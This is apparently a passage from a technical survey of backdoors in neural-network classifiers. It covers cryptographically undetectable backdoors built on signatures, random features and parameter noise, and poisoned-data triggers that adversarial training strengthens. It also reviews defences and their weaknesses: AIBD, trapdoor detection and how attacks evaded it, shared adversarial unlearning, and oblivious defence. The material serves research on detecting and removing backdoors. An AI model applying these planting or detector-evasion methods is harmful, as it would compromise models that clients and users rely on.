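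This creates a problem for certifying robustness. A reliable certification method must reject any classifier that has adversarial examples, including the backdoored one. But if the method can't distinguish the backdoored classifier from the robust original, it must reject the original too. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a "significant theoretical roadblock". The signature construction shows that the problem exists for methods that rely on queries. The argument applies to methods that read the weights only if there is also a white-box undetectable backdoor for a robust training method.

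### Undetectable with the weights in hand

A tester who reads the weights may notice the signature component. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore built a different backdoor for random Fourier features, a method that uses a network with one hidden layer. The hidden layer's weights $g_i$ and offsets $b_i$ are random and stay fixed, and training adjusts only the output weights $w_i$:

$$h(x) = \text{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\Big)$$

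An honest trainer draws each $g_i$ from a normal distribution. The attacker first chooses a secret pattern $k$, then draws each $g_i$ so that $\langle g_i, k\rangle$ is very close to a half-integer such as 0.5 or 3.5. Adding $k$ to an input then shifts the angle in every cosine by almost exactly an odd multiple of $\pi$. This reverses the sign of every cosine, so the sum also changes sign and the label flips.

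The tester would have to distinguish these weights from normally distributed ones, which is at least as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices. Assuming that these problems are hard, as encryption designed to resist quantum computers also does, is more specific than assuming that one-way functions exist. A second version, for networks with ReLU activations, relies on the hardness of sparse PCA, the problem of detecting slightly raised variance along an unknown direction that involves only a few coordinates.

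The attacker tampers only with the random numbers, so a client could receive a backdoored model even with proof that the firm ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. The client can prevent this by supplying the random numbers, but only if it already knows exactly which algorithm to run. Clients who are also paying for the firm's expertise usually don't know this.

This backdoor is easy to copy because $k$ is the same for every input, so anyone with one image before and after the attack can find $k$ by subtraction. A more serious objection, from *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), is that someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. The same search must work on honestly trained models of this type, since otherwise it would detect the backdoor. The honest models are therefore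 not robust either, and the key gives its holder little extra power. The result that only the key holder can fool an apparently robust classifier thus depends on the signature construction, which is proven undetectable only when the detector is limited to querying the model.

Bogdanov and colleagues' own backdoor lets its holder change an input substantially while the output stays almost the same, which is the opposite of what an adversarial perturbation does. They prove that the backdoor gives its holder a large advantage for deep networks with a fixed random first layer that compresses the input, and with some limits on the later layers.

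### A working signature backdoor

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, built the signature attack for image classifiers. They hid a message and its signature in the least significant bits of the pixel values, so no value changed by more than 1 on the 0-to-255 scale, whereas AdvTrojan allowed changes of up to 8 on CIFAR-10. A decoder extracts the message and signature from each image, and a verifier alongside the network checks them. If the signature is valid, the verifier gives the highest score to a wrong class.

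With a valid signature in the images, a ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 92.29% to 0.80% on CIFAR-10 and from 80.11% to 1.03% on ImageNet. When the signature was misplaced by even one pixel, accuracy didn't change.

These figures mainly show that the hiding and decoding succeed, because the verifier overrides the network. The published procedure should leave no correct labels, and the paper doesn't explain why about 1% remain. The attack also seems fragile. Ngo and colleagues assume that the attacker can alter the raw image, and compressing or resizing it afterwards would probably destroy the signature.

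The image must also be large enough to hold the signature. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, enough for a 512-bit signature from Ed25519, a common scheme. A signature from Dilithium2, which is designed to resist quantum computers, takes about 19,000 bits and fits only in the larger ImageNet images. On those images, decoding took up to 25.8 times as long as classification by the ResNet-18. The decoder has to check every image for a signature, so clean images would presumably be slow too. The formal definition covers only a model's outputs, but a user might notice the delay.

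Anyone who inspects the software will find the decoder and the verifier, so the attack is hidden only from people limited to querying the model. Ngo and colleagues also used the same design for legitimate purposes, such as proving ownership of a model. With valid signatures, their watermarked CIFAR-10 model gave the owner's chosen labels to all 100 test images, compared with 14% without valid signatures.

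### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender who can't detect a backdoor could treat every model as if it had one, but fine-tuning is unlikely to remove the signature backdoor. The defender has no images with valid signatures, so the verifier gives the same answer for every image during fine-tuning. In most natural designs, its weights therefore receive no gradient and don't change.

Goldwasser and colleagues instead propose a form of randomised smoothing that adds noise much larger than the attacker's perturbation, so that the original and attacked inputs get nearly the same output. However, an attacker who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that uses a larger perturbation, and adding more noise makes the classifier less accurate.

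Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, add that an attacker could corrupt the labels of all the points around a chosen input, so that the smoothed output is wrong too. They instead propose querying the model far from that input. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs without needing to see them.

The idea comes from a method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program for adding numbers is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. We can compute $x + y$ by choosing a random number $u$, using the program to compute $x + u$ and $y - u$, and then using it to add the two results. If the errors are independent, all three answers are right about 61% of the time ($0.85^3$). Repeating this with new values of $u$ and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

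A similar method works for a model whose correct outputs are close to a linear function of the input. The defender picks two random points on a straight line through the input, runs the model on both, and extrapolates from the results to estimate the correct output for the input. Each point on its own has the same distribution as ordinary data, so the model's output there is probably correct no matter where the attacker has hidden the wrong outputs. The defender repeats this and takes the median of the estimates.

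The basic method needs no training data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the size of the input. But extrapolation magnifies errors, so the method guarantees an error of at most $\delta$ on an input with $d$ values only if the model is accurate to within $\delta/(20d)$ on most inputs. For an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image, that is $\delta/61{,}440$.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues have similar results for polynomials and for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. These guarantees depend on the true relationship between inputs and labels, which the attacker doesn't control, and don't require trusting the model. But nobody has shown that the correct labels of photographs follow such a simple rule, so the method doesn't yet offer a defence for image classifiers.

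### Networks trained in the ordinary way

The white-box proofs from 2022 don't cover a typical image classifier, which has many layers, all adjusted during training. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in the initial random weights could remain after that training.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends white-box undetectability to a much wider range of networks. It uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites programs so that two with the same behaviour and size are impossible to tell apart in practice. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that this technique is far too slow for practical use, and that the honest networks in the proof must also contain obfuscated circuits. A defender who expects an ordinary network could reject one that contains such a circuit.

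For ordinary networks, it is hard to prove that a backdoored network matches an honestly trained one, because nobody can write down the distribution of weights that honest training produces. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by comparing the backdoored network with a trained network that has random noise added to the weights of its final layers, in amounts that shouldn't change its labels. The attack adds the same kind of noise plus a faint signal in a few weights, which lets a small fixed trigger steer the network to the target class. Distinguishing the two networks is at least as hard as sparse PCA.

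On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 99.5% of the time on a small convolutional network, 93.5% on a ResNet-18 and 99.6% on a vision transformer. Three detectors, including Neural Cleanse, had an average advantage of 0.12 across three datasets, where an advantage of 0 is no better than guessing.

Of these proofs, this one comes closest to covering the networks people use, but it guarantees that the backdoor is undetectable only relative to the noisy reference network. Honest developers don't normally add such noise, so a detector that flagged it could catch the attack. The detector would also flag the harmless reference network, which Choudhary and colleagues would count as a false alarm, but a cautious user might accept such false alarms. The backdoored networks also lost 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points of clean accuracy. If the noise alone leaves labels unchanged, as the proof requires, a defender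 who knows what accuracy to expect could treat a large loss as a warning.

None of these proofs applies to backdoors that a network learns from poisoned data, as in AdvTrojan. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that such backdoors are usually detectable in the white-box setting, because some existing defences can find the statistical traces that poisoned data leaves. The proofs based on computational hardness also describe only what happens as the security parameter grows, so they don't establish how much computation it would take to find a backdoor in a particular network of fixed size.

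## What adversarial perturbations reveal about a backdoored model

Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that backdoors learned from poisoned data usually leave traces, and adversarial perturbations are one way to look for them. An ordinary trigger gives the model a shortcut to the target class. PGD may find that shortcut when it starts from a clean image, and has to undo it when it starts from a triggered one. AdvTrojan's trigger doesn't lead to any particular class, so many of these traces may be missing. No published work seems to have tested the methods below on AdvTrojan, so one can only infer from the attack's design whether they would work.

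### When robust training helps the attacker

Adversarial training can make a backdoor easier to plant. Weng, Lee and Wu, in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020), poisoned MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and trained the same network on each with and without adversarial training. The trigger was a sticker in the bottom right corner, 3 by 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 21 by 21 on ImageNet. They put it only on images that already belonged to the target class, so the labels stayed correct.

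| Dataset | Accuracy under PGD, adversarial training | Backdoor success, standard training | Backdoor success, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.4% | 17.2% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 48.9% | 64.1% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 18.4% | 3.9% | 65.4% |

The poisoning rate was 5%, which on CIFAR-10 is half of the target class. An ImageNet class holds only about 0.1% of the images, so the rate must mean something different there.

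Adversarial training also made other triggers on correctly labelled images more effective. A watermark's success rate rose from 17.7% to 84.9% on MNIST and from 13.4% to 46.8% on ImageNet. A single-pixel trigger worked 69.8% of the time on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model and 31.1% of the time on the standard one. With only 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, adversarial training raised the sticker's success rate from 15.2% to 88.9%. A certified form of robust training, which bounds the network's output for all inputs in a box around each image, raised the sticker's success rate from 36.3% to 92.4% on MNIST.

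Some results don't fit a simple trade-off. Adding denoising layers to the standard CIFAR-10 network raised backdoor success from 64.1% to 99.6% without making the network any more robust to PGD. On MNIST, denoising layers with adversarial training gave 90.6% accuracy under PGD, but the backdoor worked only 20.8% of the time, barely more often than in the standard model.

Weng and colleagues explain the main effect with robust features. Adversarial training makes the faint cues in an image unreliable, but a small perturbation can't erase a sticker that always appears with the same label. Tsipras and colleagues got a similar effect by perturbing selected images in advance, whereas here the perturbations come from the victim's own training. A trigger that removes the blue from a small region fits this explanation less well. Weng and colleagues class it as a non-robust feature, yet adversarial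 training raised its success rate on CIFAR-10 from 33.5% to 72.4%.

According to the paper's NeurIPS meta-review (2020), reviewers found the effect interesting but questioned how Weng and colleagues described it. They thought the experiments showed that robust models rely on different features, and so more readily pick up triggers that are consistent with the image's true class. This narrower claim fits the evidence better, because a trigger with wrong labels already works almost every time under standard training, so adversarial training can barely raise its success rate.

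The finding also concerns training on poisoned data, not repairing a finished model with clean images. Adversarial training can help with repair, though Pang and colleagues found it a poor defence against IMC. *Adversarial-Inspired Backdoor Defense via Bridging Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites later work by Gao, Wu and colleagues as evidence that adversarial training helps only against certain trigger patterns.

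Weng and colleagues also tested two defences that search the training set for poisoned images by comparing the network's internal activity. When 5%, 1% and 0.5% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned, about 50%, 10% and 5% of the images each defence removed were poisoned. The same percentages of the target class were poisoned, so the defences did no better than removing images from that class at random.

Neural Cleanse, on the other hand, seemed to work better on the adversarially trained model. After it repaired the CIFAR-10 models, a complex watermark still worked 39.3% of the time in the standard model but only 1.2% of the time in the adversarially trained one. In both comparisons, however, the standard model had learned from wrongly labelled trigger images and the robust model from correctly labelled ones, so either the labelling or the adversarial training could explain the results.

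These findings make it unclear why an attacker would use AdvTrojan. Its intended victims want robust models, which are unusually easy to backdoor with a plain sticker. The sticker needs no wrong labels or test-time perturbation, and it can work with far less poisoned data. AdvTrojan's remaining advantage is that Neural Cleanse has trouble finding it. Its trigger probably doesn't benefit from robust models being easier to backdoor, because it appears on correctly labelled images from every class and so doesn't predict any of them.

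### Drift towards the target class

If a backdoor brings the target class closer to every image, an untargeted perturbation should often change the label to that class. Niu, Sun and colleagues reported this in 2024 for convolutional networks. A defender who doesn't know the trigger could perturb some clean images, count the resulting labels and suspect that the most common one is the backdoor's target.

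The pattern is much weaker in the models that *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) examines. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and passes information between them. The study used publicly available backdoored transformers for CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. Attackers had poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of the training data. PGD had a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale and ran for 5 steps on clean images and 15 on triggered ones.

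On CIFAR-100, few perturbed clean images were classified as the target class. The share was 0.2% for the Blended backdoor, below the roughly 1% that an even spread across classes would give. It was 0.6% to 0.8% for TrojanNN, 1.9% to 4.1% for WaNet, which slightly warps the image, and highest for BPP. Even where the target class received about 5% of images, some other classes received similar shares. Results on Tiny ImageNet were similar, while those on CIFAR-10 were closer to the earlier finding. Counting labels may therefore work mainly when there are few classes.

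Karayalçin and colleagues also checked whether the perturbations use the backdoor internally. Much as Abad and colleagues did, they computed a backdoor direction from the average change the trigger causes in the model's activity, but they did so at every layer. Removing one such direction from the weights cut the backdoor's average success rate across 33 models from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The direction therefore accounts for most of the backdoor's effect.

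They then compared this direction with the change that PGD causes. For WaNet and BPP, the two were clearly similar in the middle layers when clean images moved to the target class, which suggests that PGD had found something like the trigger. For BadNets, the similarity appeared only in the final layers, and the researchers attribute most of it to the new label itself. This difference makes sense because a perturbation with a budget of 8 can imitate a faint trigger but not an opaque patch.

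Applied to AdvTrojan, a count of labels would probably reveal nothing, because the attack has no fixed target class.

### Triggered images that resist perturbation

PGD gives a stronger sign when it starts from an image with the trigger. Yin and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of six ordinary backdoors, trained a ResNet-18 on each poisoned dataset, and counted the PGD steps needed to change the model's label for each image. Triggered images generally needed more steps than clean ones. When the label changed, at least 40% of triggered images got their true label, compared with about 11% if the new label were chosen at random from the other nine classes.

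A rough formula explains the extra steps. Let $s$ be the lead of the current label over its nearest rival, and $\alpha$ the step size. If the lead falls at a steady rate, changing the label takes about

$$k \approx \frac{s}{\alpha\,\|\nabla_x s\|_1}$$

steps, where $\|\nabla_x s\|_1$ adds up the sizes of the gradient over all the pixels. An ordinary trigger makes the model very confident in the target class, which raises $s$. Once the perturbation has cancelled the trigger's effect, the original object is still in the picture, so the true label often returns.

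Yin and colleagues turned this into a defence called AIBD, for someone who has the poisoned training set:

1. Train a model on all the data, including the poisoned images.
2. Run PGD on every training image and record the number of steps and the new label.
3. Treat the 20% of images that needed the most steps as poisoned, replace their labels with the new ones, and retrain.
4. Lower that share by 2 percentage points at a time until the model's accuracy is close to its original level.

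The ranking also uses the size of each image's gradient, which tends to be smaller for poisoned images. On CIFAR-10, AIBD isolated 98.35% of the poisoned images in the five attacks with reported figures, and wrongly isolated 1.35% of the clean ones. The triggers' success rate fell from at least 98% to below 1% for all six backdoors, and accuracy fell by less than 2 points on average. Most of the protection comes from finding the poisoned images. The average success rate was 1.26% when the new labels were random, compared with 0.33% when they came from PGD. The method was less effective when only 1% of the data was poisoned, because the weaker backdoor made poisoned and clean images harder to separate.

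Triggered images also return to their true label in transformers. Karayalçin and colleagues found that roughly 20% to 50% of triggered CIFAR-100 images did so. In the later layers, PGD moved the model's activity strongly against the backdoor direction, even for images that ended up in some other class. They conclude that PGD uses the extra steps to reverse the backdoor feature. However, the backdoor direction in the later layers partly represents the target class itself, so any perturbation that moves an image out of that class would move activity against it, which may explain part of the effect. Perturbing untriggered images from the target class would show how much of the effect depends on the trigger.

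With AdvTrojan, triggered images should instead need fewer steps than clean ones. In the earlier invented example, the trigger raised the score from 1 to 3.5 but also made it fall 26 times as fast under perturbation. If each step increased the perturbation's strength by 0.01, the clean image would need about 50 steps and the triggered one only 7. AIBD would therefore tend to isolate clean images and miss the poisoned ones.

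A defender could look instead for images that need unusually few steps to change label. This might work on MNIST, where the infected model withstands most perturbations when the trigger is absent. It would be harder on CIFAR-10, where many clean images also change label easily. A defender could run the same check on incoming images, because the model remains fragile around an AdvTrojan image after the attack changes its label.

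### Recovering a working trigger

Perturbations can also reveal what a trigger looks like. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2021), in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, built on the observation that perturbations computed for a standard network look like noise, while those for a robust network show recognisable features of the wrong class. They made a poisoned classifier more robust by putting a denoising network in front of it and applying randomised smoothing, then computed large untargeted perturbations for the combined system.

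Patches of unusual colour often stood out in the perturbed images. A person chose a patch, cropped it or made a new square from its colours, and stamped the result on other images as a new trigger. The new triggers came from a single test image, and finding them didn't require the training data or the original trigger. The tests used ImageNet photographs and three backdoors, two of which use correctly labelled poisoned images.

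| Backdoor | Two classes, original trigger | Two classes, best new trigger | Multi-class, original trigger | Multi-class, best new trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.60% | 98.80% | 72.60% | 89.20% |
| Hidden trigger | 94.00% | 99.80% | 74.55% | 82.30% |
| Clean-label | 90.00% | 93.80% | 58.95% | 67.90% |

The comparison somewhat favours the new triggers, because it compares the best of several with one original, and the original multi-class triggers were fairly weak. But Sun and colleagues also applied the same procedure to a clean classifier, a control that Abad and colleagues' later work on alternative triggers lacks. The two resulting patches caused error rates of only 8.04% and 1.84%. The new triggers therefore seem to exploit the backdoor rather than a weakness that every classifier has.

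The new triggers need not resemble the original. One backdoor used a black-and-white pattern, chosen because its colours also occur in pandas, one of the two classes. The perturbed images showed no coloured patch that would reveal the backdoor, but noisy crops from them still worked as triggers 88.60% and 83.00% of the time, compared with 75.80% for the original. This is a problem for an attacker who wants exclusive control of the model, but it helps a defender show that a backdoor exists.

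This method needs a person, which limits how many models a defender can inspect. Sun and colleagues consider human inspection an advantage because an attacker could design triggers to fool an automatic inspector.

An inspector might overlook AdvTrojan's trigger, a white square, even if it appeared in one of these pictures. Stamping the square on other images would leave their labels correct, so it would seem harmless. To see its effect, the inspector would also have to run PGD on the stamped images. The square may not appear in the pictures at all, because the infected model barely responds to a faint version of it.

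### Backdoors as traps

A model's owner can exploit the same connection by planting backdoors, which *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2019) calls trapdoors. For each class the owner wants to protect, the owner trains the model to assign that class to any image carrying a secret, faint pattern. An attacker who looks for a perturbation towards that class should find the trapdoor before any natural weakness, because it is easier to find.

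The owner records the average feature vector of images with the pattern. The detector flags an incoming image when the cosine distance between its feature vector and this average falls below a threshold. The threshold determines the false positive rate. Shan and colleagues tested six perturbation methods on digits, road signs, faces and CIFAR-10 images, and report that the detector caught more than 94% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5%.

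Two differences in setup may explain why many transformers showed no such drift. The attackers here aimed at protected classes, whereas Karayalçin and colleagues used untargeted PGD. The trapdoors were also faint (about 10% opacity in Shan and colleagues' example), and PGD can imitate a faint pattern more easily than an opaque patch.

Shan and colleagues proved that an image will probably receive the protected class if its features are close enough to those of the trapdoor, but they didn't prove that an attacker must produce such an image. In *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020), Carlini reduced the basic version's detection rate to 0% without larger perturbations. Shan and colleagues responded by adding randomness and checking more layers, but the attack in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*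 (2021) also evaded trapdoor detection, as the defence's designers confirmed.

An AdvTrojan attacker might avoid trapdoors unintentionally, because they can compute the perturbation on their own vanilla model, which has no trapdoors to attract it. However, a defender who adds trapdoors to an infected model has to retrain it, which might weaken the original backdoor.

### Unlearning shared adversarial examples

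*Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses perturbations to repair a model without finding the trigger. Its method, SAU, is one of the repairs in the re-activation experiments. SAU treats a triggered image as a particular adversarial example. If the perturbation budget is large enough to include the trigger, a model that resists every allowed perturbation must also resist the trigger.

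Ordinary adversarial training would therefore work in principle, but it spends effort on perturbations that have nothing to do with the backdoor and can lower accuracy a great deal. SAU narrows the search by comparing the model under repair with the original backdoored model. If a triggered image fooled the original and still fools the repaired model, both must assign it to the target class. The defender therefore only needs to remove shared adversarial examples, which give both models the same wrong label. Assuming that the trigger worked on every image in the original model, Wei and colleagues proved that

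$$R_{\text{backdoor}} \le R_{\text{shared}} \le R_{\text{adv}}$$

These are the shares of images on which the trigger works, on which some allowed perturbation produces a shared error, and on which some allowed perturbation produces any error.

The method alternates between two steps. With $\theta_0$ for the backdoored weights and $\theta$ for those under repair, PGD first looks for a shared adversarial example by maximising

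$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\Big[L(\theta, x+\delta, y) + L(\theta_0, x+\delta, y)\Big] - \text{JS}\Big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, f_{\theta_0}(x+\delta)\Big)$$

The bracket rewards perturbations that fool both models. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart their class probabilities are, so subtracting it favours agreement. The second step adjusts $\theta$ to minimise

$$L(\theta, x, y) - \ln\big(1 - p_\theta(\tilde y \mid x+\delta)\big)$$

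where $\tilde y$ is the wrong label from the backdoored model and $p_\theta$ the probability that the repaired model gives it. If the backdoored model labels the perturbed image correctly, the second term is zero.

With clean images equal to 5% of the training set, SAU cut the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 from 95.03% to 1.53% for BadNets and from 99.92% to 6.14% for Blended. Accuracy on clean images fell by 2 to 2.5 percentage points. The repaired model can still mislabel triggered images, because SAU's second step only pushes it away from the old wrong label. On Tiny ImageNet, Blended's success rate fell to 0.06%, but the repaired model labelled only 25.27% of the triggered images correctly, about half its accuracy on clean ones. The backdoor could also still be re-activated, even when the original trigger rarely worked.

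SAU worked against WaNet on CIFAR-10 but failed on Tiny ImageNet. Wei and colleagues attribute the failure to the perturbation budget, which was 0.2 for pixel values from 0 to 1. WaNet's largest pixel change averaged 0.172 on CIFAR-10 but 0.348 on Tiny ImageNet, outside the range that SAU searches. The budget can't be the whole explanation, because the white patch in BadNets can change a dark pixel by much more than 0.2, and SAU removed that backdoor on both datasets. Perhaps a faint patch activates the BadNets backdoor enough for SAU to unlearn it, but a slight warp doesn't do the same for WaNet.

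AdvTrojan falls outside the theory for a more basic reason. The bound limits how often the trigger alone produces the target class, but AdvTrojan's trigger alone leaves the label correct even before any repair. The argument could be extended to treat the trigger and the perturbation as one large change, but SAU's budget would then have to be large enough to add a white square to a dark background. That takes a change of 0.75 or more on MNIST, and a search with that budget could make the image unrecognizable. Within the usual budget, PGD would mostly explore images on which the infected model is already robust. The extra training might still weaken the backdoor by accident, but to target it, SAU would need the trigger in its training images, and Adaptive Neural Cleanse failed to find that trigger.
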